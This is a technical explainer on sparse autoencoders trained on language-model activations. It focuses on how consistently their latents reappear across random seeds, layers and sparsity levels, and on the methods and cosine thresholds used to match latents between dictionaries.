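# Checking sparse autoencoder findings across layers, sparsity levels and random seeds

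## What a sparse autoencoder finds, and what layer, sparsity and seed change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can understand. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and each layer of the model takes the vector as input and adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that many SAE studies still use, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

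Those numbers rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents many more properties than it has dimensions, so it stores them as directions that share the same numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that methods like SAEs can return readable parts even where no superposition exists.

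To make the training data, researchers run the model over a large body of text and save one vector per token, usually from the residual stream after a given layer and sometimes from the output of that layer's attention block or feedforward block (MLP). The SAE then learns, without labels, to rebuild each vector from a few of its own hidden units. The training runs are long. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) used a billion tokens of web text per SAE in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 40 billion tokens for an SAE with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

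### The network and its loss

Write $x$ for one activation vector with $d$ numbers, and $n$ for the width, the number of hidden units. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix whose row $i$ is the encoder direction of hidden unit $i$. The more $x$ points in that direction, the more strongly the unit responds. The $n$ numbers in $b_{\text{enc}}$ shift these responses up or down, and the activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero, which leaves the sparse code $z$. $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix whose column $i$ is the decoder direction of unit $i$, and these $n$ decoder directions make up the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active units' decoder directions, each multiplied by its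 $z_i$, plus the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the encoder subtracts from $x$.

Training adjusts all of these to lower the average over tokens of

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(z)$ penalizes codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, is an optional term, usually added to revive dead units, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of units die without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE when they used them. Some limit on activity is essential because $n$ is normally several times $d$, so an SAE could otherwise copy $x$ straight through and reveal nothing.

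A latent is a hidden unit of an SAE. A feature is a property or direction that the language model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) keep the two terms separate for this reason in *Sparse but Wrong*, but much of the literature uses "feature" for both. When researchers report that two SAEs learned different features, they have nearly always measured a difference between latents.

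### How five designs set sparsity

The sparsity level, L0, is the average number of latents active per token. The common architectures reach it in different ways. Below, $a$ is the encoder's output before $\sigma$ is applied.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty. Here $\sigma(a_i) = \max(0, a_i)$, and $S(z)$ is the sum of the $z_i$. The sum stands in for the count of active latents, because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and gives training nothing to follow. The substitute has a cost: it also pushes down the size of activations that ought to be large. Training could even dodge the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so the standard recipe holds those directions at length one.
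- TopK. The activation function keeps the $k$ largest entries of $a$ for each token and sets the rest to zero. There is no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK. In a batch of $B$ tokens, the function keeps the $B \times k$ largest entries overall, so $k$ is only an average. Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's code no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch.
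- JumpReLU. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. An entry $a_i$ above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the count of active latents itself, and get round the missing slope with an approximate gradient that applies only in a narrow window around each threshold.
- Matryoshka. This design changes the reconstruction term. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < n$ and add up the errors of the reconstructions that use only the first $m_1$ latents, only the first $m_2$, and so on. The early latents therefore have to do a passable job alone, which favours general concepts. Sparsity comes from whatever activation function goes with it: BatchTopK in their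 runs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, plain ReLU in a toy model.

The number $k$ directly fixes how many latents are active, whereas the coefficient $\lambda$ affects this number indirectly. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent's threshold settles where its borderline activations reduce the reconstruction error by about $\lambda$. The number of latents that exceed their thresholds on a typical token depends on the model, the layer, the width and the scale of the activations, so it isn't known before training.

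The coefficients that Bussmann and colleagues needed show how badly a price travels. To bring JumpReLU SAEs near an L0 of 16, 32 and 64 they used 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. The ratio between the two models falls from 5 at the sparsest setting to 1.25 at the densest, so not even a constant conversion factor would have worked. *Priors in Time* (2025) puts the same contrast in the language of optimisation: TopK and BatchTopK are constraints, and the multiplier that plays the part of $\lambda$ adjusts itself, per token for TopK and per batch for BatchTopK, until the count comes out right. With a penalty, $\lambda$ stays put and L0 moves. (A BatchTopK SAE can drift a little too once the fixed threshold is in place, if the new text differs from the training text.)

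### The usual measures of quality

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average vector. Gao and colleagues report the ratio itself, as normalised mean squared error, so a value of 0.2 in their paper would be an explained variance of 0.8.

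Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE tests, defines it as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$, where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. High values can overstate the quality of the reconstruction, because zeroing the residual stream harms prediction so much that almost any reconstruction does better. The 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

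An auto-interpretation score measures how accurately a language model can predict which new texts will activate a latent. The model first reads other texts that activate the latent and writes a description of it, then uses that description to make the predictions.

In sparse probing, researchers take a concept with labeled examples, such as positive sentiment, pick the few latents whose activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on only those latents. Karvonen and colleagues focus on classifiers that use a single latent.

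Feature absorption is a fault in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some cases because a more specific latent covers them. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on every token starting with E except Elephant. Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the term, found the same pattern in a toy BatchTopK SAE. Absorption scores measure how often this happens, so lower scores are better.

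### What each choice changes

Training an SAE means finding encoder and decoder weights that minimise the loss on vectors from layer $\ell$ at a given L0, starting from random weights. The choice of layer sets the training vectors, the sparsity level sets the L0, and the seed sets the initial weights.

Changing the layer changes the data the SAE is trained on. The vectors after layer 20 differ from those after layer 12 because eight more layers have added to them, so SAEs trained at these two layers solve different problems. If their dictionaries differ, the difference may well come from the language model itself.

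Changing L0 alters the objective, or the constraint on it, but not the data. The best dictionary for reconstructing vectors from 16 active latents need not contain the best one for 64, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that setting L0 too low makes latents blend correlated features.

Changing the seed changes only which solution training reaches, not the data or the objective. For example, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 activations from the same GPT-2 model, with identical data and settings. Any differences among the 96 dictionaries therefore come from the training procedure.

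"Seed" has two meanings in this literature, and researchers do not always specify which they mean. One seed sets the SAE's random initial weights. Another sets the data, either the order in which the vectors arrive or the sample of text they come from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the initial weights. Their first two SAEs received the same data in the same order, yet shared just 42% of their latents. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), a single seed controls both the initial weights and the samples used for training and evaluation. Both designs are reasonable, but a disagreement between runs of the second kind could come from either source. To separate the two, researchers can vary one seed while holding the other fixed, and record both.

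SAEs can also share a seed without researchers noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. A concurrent study had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, and the shared seed may explain some of its success. The network under study also has its own training seed. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, varies that seed and the SAE's seed separately. Large language models usually have only one trained copy, so researchers can vary only the SAE's seed.

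### Why one problem has many answers

Some of the multiplicity is harmless. Reordering the latents of a trained SAE does not change its function or its dictionary, as long as encoder rows and decoder columns move together. In classical dictionary learning, flipping the signs of both a direction and its coefficient also leaves their product unchanged, and *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) calls the resulting minima benign for that reason. Most SAEs rule out sign flips by allowing only positive activations, and fixing decoder directions at length one prevents rescaling. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

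One reason SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different latents is that the loss is not convex. On a convex loss, the average of two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. An SAE and a copy with its latents reordered have the same loss, but averaging their weights turns each latent into a blend of two unrelated directions and ruins the reconstruction. The loss therefore has many separate local optima, and gradient descent ends up in one that it can reach from its starting weights. This would not matter if the optima differed only in the order of their latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they measured to local optima that differ in more than order, and add that one might have expected these to overlap more than they did.

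Overcompleteness, having more latents than dimensions, can leave even a perfect optimiser with several equally good dictionaries. If some of the activations lie in a plane, four latents pointing north, east, south and west can reconstruct every point in it exactly, with two active at a time. A point to the north-east, for example, combines north and east. Rotating all four directions by 10, 30 or 45 degrees gives a new dictionary that works just as well. The error is zero and L0 is 2 in every case, but the dictionaries share no directions. *PhysSAE* claims more generally that infinitely many overcomplete dictionaries can achieve the same reconstruction and sparsity.

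*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews a theoretical guarantee against some of this ambiguity. It uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2m$, no vector has two different exact representations with $m$ active latents. The plane fails this test for two active latents, which need a spark above 4, because any three directions in a plane are dependent and so the spark is at most 3. Even where the condition holds, it determines the code for a given dictionary, but not which dictionary training will find. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs on language models do not achieve. The lowest loss does not reliably identify the true dictionary either. The 2019 paper on ℓ1-minimisation constructs a case, without any overcompleteness, in which the dictionary that generated the data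 does not have the lowest loss.

### From an activation to a published claim

Suppose a team reports that latent 4,112 at layer 12 detects legal citations. The team runs a language model over a billion tokens of web text, a few of which come from court opinions. When the model processes the "U.S." in "410 U.S. 113", its residual stream holds a vector at each layer. The team saves the one after layer 12 because that layer is near the middle and other groups have worked there. It then trains a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and sets $k$, and therefore L0, to 32, a common value. Nobody changes the training script's default seed of 0, which determines the initial direction of every latent and, in this script, the order of the data.

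After training, latent 4,112 is strongly active on that "U.S.". The team collects the texts on which it is most active, and a language model describes them as legal citations. The description gets an auto-interpretation score of 0.9. The team puts the sentence in a paper with the layer but neither $k$ nor the seed, and the number 4,112 identifies the latent only within this one file. The wording also goes beyond what the team measured. "Detects" suggests that the latent is active on nearly all citations and on little else, but the score covers a sample of texts. Most readers will also take "legal citations" to be a feature of the language model, although the evidence so far concerns one latent in one SAE.

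A latent with a high-scoring description can be matched to a very different latent in an SAE trained with another seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest partner that their matching procedure could assign to it in the SAE with the other seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10, and its description concerned characters embedded inside longer words. They chose this pair to make the contrast as sharp as possible, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur. In the same comparison, a latent for adverbs of frequency, whose description scored 0.94, had a partner with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

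## State the claim and say what should hold across runs

The team that found latent 4,112 could put any of these sentences in its paper:

- "SAEs at layer 12 learn a latent for legal citations." This claims that a particular latent exists.
- "After layer 12, the model's activations distinguish legal citations from other text." This claims that the language model represents a concept at some place.
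- "Seventy percent of the latents have a description that scores above 0.8." This gives an aggregate property of a dictionary.
- "Ablating the latent makes the model worse at completing citations." This is a causal claim. To ablate a latent, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation vector. To steer with it, they add its decoder direction.
- "TopK SAEs learn more such latents than ReLU SAEs." This ranks two architectures.

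A new training run tests each sentence differently. The table shows what to expect if the claim is true.

| Claim | New seed | New L0 | New layer | What may change | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular latent exists | Most new SAEs contain a match | Nearby values give a match; distant ones need not | No match needed | The latent's number, exact direction and frequency | Most new seeds give no match at the same layer and L0 |
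| The model represents a concept at some place | The new latents, singly or together, still separate texts with the concept from texts without it | The same, if the reconstruction is good enough to keep the concept | It holds at the layers that the claim names, perhaps nowhere else | Which latents carry the concept, and how many | A good classifier on the raw activations does no better than chance |
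| A dictionary has an aggregate property | The value stays in a narrow range | The value may move, but a claimed trend persists | It holds at the layers that the claim covers | Every individual latent | Seeds differ by as much as the reported effect |
| Ablating or steering a latent has a causal effect | The matching latent, or a small group, changes the output in the same way | The output changes in the same way, perhaps by a different amount | It holds at the layer of the intervention | The number of latents involved and the steering strength | Control latents have the same effect, or the matches in new SAEs have none |
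| One architecture beats another | It wins by more than the spread between seeds | It wins at every L0 in the claimed range | It wins at the layers that the claim covers | The size of the gap | The order reverses within the range, or the gap is within the spread between seeds |

The seed column sets the strictest requirement because a new seed changes neither the model nor the data. A claim about the model should therefore hold for every seed, though it need not hold at every layer. In "410 U.S. 113", for example, the model cannot treat "U.S." as part of a citation until an attention layer has brought in information from the preceding "410".

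If the team claims only that latent 4,112 in its own SAE is active on legal citations, it needs more text to check this, but it doesn't need a second SAE. This claim may be enough for someone who wants to use that one SAE as a citation detector.

If a latent does not reappear in a new SAE, that is only weak evidence against a claim about the model, because the new SAE may spread the concept over several latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which do not reappear individually, together span subspaces that do. Finding a latent with a convincing description is also weak evidence for a claim about the model. The same paper cites earlier work in which automatic interpretation gave plausible descriptions even in random settings. The team should therefore also test for the concept in the raw activations, which do not depend on the SAE's seed.

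Aggregate claims can hold even when most individual latents change, but this has to be measured. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of latents recurred across three seeds in a model with 14.5 million parameters, and warns against treating single latents as robust biomarkers. Its main findings, including an advantage in predicting mortality, "appeared stable" in the runs examined. The study did not measure how much these findings varied between seeds, so they still need the test in the table.

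Part of a causal claim doesn't depend on the SAE's seed. Once the team has saved the decoder direction of latent 4,112, adding it to the same activations will always change the model's output in the same way. The seed matters if the team calls this the direction for legal citations, because an SAE trained with another seed may have a different direction with the same description.

### Leask and colleagues: incomplete and divisible dictionaries

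Researchers disagree about how often a latent should have a match in another SAE. The most ambitious hope was that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down into simpler ones). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested completeness and atomicity with two procedures.

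SAE stitching moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Researchers add a single latent's contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction and measure how the error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

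They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents below 0.7 mostly reduced the error and latents above it mostly increased it. For Gemma Scope, the threshold was 0.4.

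In a comparison of the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29 and the larger one's is 2.52. On other inputs the errors are closer, at 2.70 and 2.23. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so part of that error came from missing features.

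Reconstruction latents have to be swapped rather than added. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two SAEs when their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group together. The swaps almost always lowered L0. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could turn one SAE step by step into the next larger one.

Some latents in the larger SAE each closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. Suppose the data contain three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. A sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information.

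Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

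The meta-SAE results are good evidence that many latents are combinations, though the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The main experiments varied width, with the layer fixed within each model and L0 between about 35 and 44, so they don't show how much two seeds disagree. The paper's appendix compares GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, which presumably differed only in their seed, and finds that 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, though several latents may share the same counterpart. An Einstein latent could reappear with every seed at one width and still be a combination, so a test across seeds cannot show that a latent is a basic unit.

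Paulo and Belrose varied the seed and found that only 30% of latents were shared in their largest comparison. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the same space differently without either being wrong, so a claim that a particular latent exists is mainly a claim about an SAE.

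### Song and colleagues: agreement as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, think it is too early to give up on consistency. They argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Research groups reuse each other's SAEs and descriptions, and they choose latents to ablate or steer. If the latents depend on the seed, the results may too. They accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration, but want researchers to support claims about causes or safety with measured stability. They answer the objection that circuits matter more than single features by arguing that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change with every run.

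PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient) is the average absolute cosine similarity between the latents of two dictionaries, with each latent in one paired with a different latent in the other to make that average as high as possible. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on layer 8 of Pythia 160M (16,384 latents, three seeds) and 0.79 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (65,536 latents, two seeds). Within each set, the runs differed only in their random initialisation. ReLU SAEs scored lower, at 0.47 and 0.57, but Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK.

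The 0.82 figure is a best case, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia, this was $k = 20$, the lowest of six values. They warn in their appendix that high agreement together with poor reconstruction can mean that $k$ is too low, because the SAEs then consistently learn the same incomplete set of features.

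The 0.82 is also an average similarity, not the share of latents that have a match, so it doesn't directly contradict the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Similarity varied widely between latents, with matched pairs averaging 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent group.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs. If the encoder can recover any code with $k$ active latents from the vector that the decoder makes out of it, the dictionary's spark exceeds $2k$, the condition for unique codes. A theorem from dictionary learning adds that if two dictionaries with this property both reconstruct a rich enough set of vectors perfectly, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. For width $n$, the set in the theorem has

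$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

vectors. With 16,384 latents and $k = 20$ this is about $10^{133}$, and the Pythia SAEs trained on $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this condition on real activations, and treat high agreement there as an empirical result.

Their experiments with artificial data are more useful for interpreting disagreement between seeds. When the width equalled the number of true features and $k$ was correct, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with a mean similarity of 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was still 0.95, but agreement between seeds was only 0.77. The spare latents were near-duplicates, and each run had a different selection of them. (Part of the gap arises because the recovery score uses 80 matched latents and the agreement score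 uses all 160.) With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Two seeds can therefore disagree because the SAE is too wide or too narrow, but the SAEs failed to learn most of the features only when they were too narrow.

*Position* (2025) is the preprint of the 2026 paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The two versions have the same eight authors, code repository and main figures, but the preprint's wording is stronger. It called consistency an "essential evaluation criterion" and said that TopK training directly optimises for the conditions of the theorem. The ACL version drops the claim about training and recommends the score mainly for people who design, compare or share SAEs. A one-off applied study may do better to use its computing time for longer training or a wider search of settings, as long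 as it lists the missing consistency check as a limitation.

### PhysSAE: different directions, similar effects?

*PhysSAE* looks like a counterexample to Song and colleagues' claim that reliable higher-level findings need stable latents. For each of six physics problems, the researchers trained three networks with different seeds, then trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network, for 54 SAEs in all. When they varied only the SAE seed, matched latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7.

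*PhysSAE* claims that causal localisation still holds across seeds. For a physical quantity such as a shock front, the researchers picked the latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They subtracted that latent's contribution from the network's last hidden layer and mapped where in space and time the output changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% for principal components. *PhysSAE* reports that this measure had a standard deviation below 0.05 across seeds for four of the six problems, and concludes that localisation is a property of the network rather than of a particular dictionary.

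But those seeds were network seeds. The published procedure runs the ablations with only the first of the three SAEs on each network, so the paper doesn't show what happens when the SAE seed changes and the network stays fixed. The results table doesn't confirm the 0.05 either. Its standard deviations range from 0.11 to 0.33, though these may include differences between physical quantities as well as between seeds.

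The measure is also weaker evidence of a causal role than it sounds. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the change at each point is the latent's activity there multiplied by a constant. The map of the effect therefore shows only where the latent is active. A latent that is active in only a small region scores well whatever its direction, as long as ablating it has some effect. By the definition in the paper's methods section, control latents with similar average activity were more localised than the chosen ones on four of the six problems, although the results section presents the same numbers as favourable. The experiment supports only the aggregate claim that SAE latents have more localised effects than principal components.

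To test the causal claim across SAE seeds, the researchers could pick the best latent for the shock front separately in each of the three SAEs on one network, ablate each, and compare the changes in the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends a similar check for matched pairs, with studies reporting how many pass a test on the model's output as well as how many have a high cosine similarity. In its experiments on DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

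## Decide when two dictionaries contain the same feature

Every seed test in the table above depends on a rule for when latents in two SAEs count as the same. Latents are numbered arbitrarily in each run, so researchers usually compare decoder directions. This requires only the two saved SAEs, but it ignores when each latent is active, so a careful study also checks activations and the model's output.

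### Pairing latents by direction

Let $d_i$ be the decoder directions of SAE A and $d'_j$ those of SAE B. The first step is to scale each of them to length one. If training rescaled the activations, both dictionaries must also return to the model's own coordinates, which Gerasimov and colleagues achieve by folding the rescaling into the SAE's weights. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair,

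$$C_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j .$$

For two SAEs with 16,384 latents each, this gives a table of 268 million numbers.

There are two common ways to pick partners from this table. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent in A the latent in B with the highest similarity, so several latents in A can end up with the same partner. The average of these highest values is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

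$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j C_{ij}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the best one-to-one assignment, the ordering $\pi$ of B's latents that maximises $\sum_i C_{i,\pi(i)}$.

An example with three latents per SAE shows how the results can differ. Direction $b_1$ lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$, 20 degrees from $a_1$ and 25 degrees from $a_2$. Direction $b_2$ is in the same plane, 50 degrees from $a_1$ on the opposite side from $a_2$. Directions $a_3$ and $b_3$ are 30 degrees apart and at right angles to the other four.

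| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Nearest-neighbour matching assigns $b_1$ to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. The MMCS is 0.90, and all three latents in A clear a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm can use $b_1$ only once. Matching $a_1$ to $b_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_2$ would give a total of 1.72. Matching $a_2$ to $b_1$ and $a_1$ to $b_2$ gives 2.42, so the algorithm chooses that. The mean is then 0.81, and $a_1$ falls below the threshold even though it belongs to the closest pair in the table.

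The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from B, the nearest neighbour of $b_2$ is $a_1$, with a similarity of 0.64, so only two of the three latents have a match and the MMCS falls to 0.82. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages the scores from the two directions for this or a similar reason.

To check whether a particular latent exists in a new SAE, nearest-neighbour matching from the original SAE to the new one is the natural choice, since it doesn't matter if another latent has the same match. To measure how much two dictionaries overlap, one-to-one matching is better, because it stops a single latent in one dictionary from counting as the match for several near-copies in the other. On real SAEs of equal width, the choice has made little difference so far. Paulo and Belrose found essentially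 the same share of matches either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched latents had an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest-neighbour matching, which takes much less compute.

Some studies take the absolute value of the cosine, including Jedryszek and Crook, and Song and colleagues in their PW-MCC score. That suits classical dictionary learning but not most SAEs, whose activations are never negative. In these SAEs, latents that write $d$ and $-d$ push the model in opposite directions, so it is safer not to count them as a match.

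### Requiring the encoder to agree

A latent's encoder direction matters too, so Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoders and once on the encoders. Latents $i$ and $j$ count as shared only if

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad C^{\text{dec}}_{ij} \ge 0.7, \qquad C^{\text{enc}}_{ij} \ge 0.7.$$

In their first pair of SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 where the two assignments chose the same partner and 0.33 where they didn't. The extra condition therefore mostly removed matches that were already poor.

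The strict rule can remove far more matches. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of latents had a nearest neighbour with decoder similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% counted as shared under the strict rule. A paper could report either number as "the share of features that reappear".

Part of such a gap may be harmless. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so the encoder weights for them hardly affect anything and can stay near their random starting values. Two encoders can then have a low cosine and still respond to the same images. Adding a penalty on large weights, which would shrink these leftover weights, raised the strictly shared fraction to 12.5%, though it also changed the dictionary in other ways. The strict rule gives a conservative lower bound, so a low value is a reason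 to check the activations before concluding that the latents differ.

The 12.5% is a share of all latents, and the share rises to 22.5% among live latents (those whose encoder and decoder directions still roughly agree). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for an SAE on Pythia 70M in which 69% of latents never activated. Only 3.4% of all its latents reappeared in both other seeds, compared with about 16% of the live ones. Dead latents receive little or no training, so there is no reason to expect them to match across seeds. A study should therefore give both figures and state how it defined "live".

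### What a cosine of 0.7 allows

Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. At that threshold, the projection of one unit vector onto the other has length 0.7, so it accounts for $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the vector's squared length. The remaining 51% comes from the component perpendicular to the other vector.

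A cosine threshold can match latents that point in different directions. Suppose two dictionaries each have four latents in a plane, pointing north, east, south and west, and the second dictionary is then rotated. At any rotation, each latent in the first dictionary is within 45 degrees of one in the second, which means a cosine of at least 0.707. With a threshold of 0.7, every latent would count as matched, even when the dictionaries have no direction in common. Random directions in 768 dimensions do not come this close to each other, but latents crowded into a small subspace can.

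Matching is also not transitive. If $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, each with a cosine of 0.7, the two angles can add up to 91 degrees, and the cosine between $a$ and $c$ is then $2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$. Following a latent across seeds or layers by successive matches can therefore lead to an unrelated direction in two steps. To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 after two steps, each match needs a cosine $t$ with $2t^2 - 1 \ge 0.7$, or at least about 0.92. Comparing every run directly with one anchor SAE, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

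The threshold has no deep justification. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from Leask and colleagues, who had chosen it for a different purpose, distinguishing novel latents from reconstruction latents in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose chose it after plotting the share of matches against the threshold. Their similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so a threshold between the two is reasonable, but similarities in another model may not split this way.

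Gerasimov and colleagues found that stricter thresholds lowered the share of stable latents and raised the share of unstable ones in every architecture they compared, but the order of the architectures stayed the same. Comparisons between SAEs thus seem less sensitive to the threshold than absolute figures such as "42% shared". *PhysSAE* reports the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which takes little extra computation once the cosines have been calculated. A curve showing the share at every threshold would be better still.

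### The level expected by chance

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are nearly orthogonal on average. Their cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ its distribution is close to normal. The probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. A latent that picks its best partner has $n$ chances, so the best cosine will be near the value that one candidate in $n$ exceeds:

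$$n\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

For $n = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this gives 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates the average, which is about 0.14 by a more exact calculation. Dimension affects the result much more than width does. Increasing the width to 131,072 latents raises the formula's value only to 0.18, whereas 16,384 latents in a small network with $d = 128$ give up to 0.39 by chance alone. An MMCS of 0.4 would therefore be strong evidence of some agreement in GPT-2 small, but almost no evidence of agreement in the small network.

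In GPT-2 small, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from the zero average for random directions, so no single match at that level is due to chance. The baseline matters for low averages, because a mean similarity of 0.2 is hardly above chance even though it can look like a weak but real relationship.

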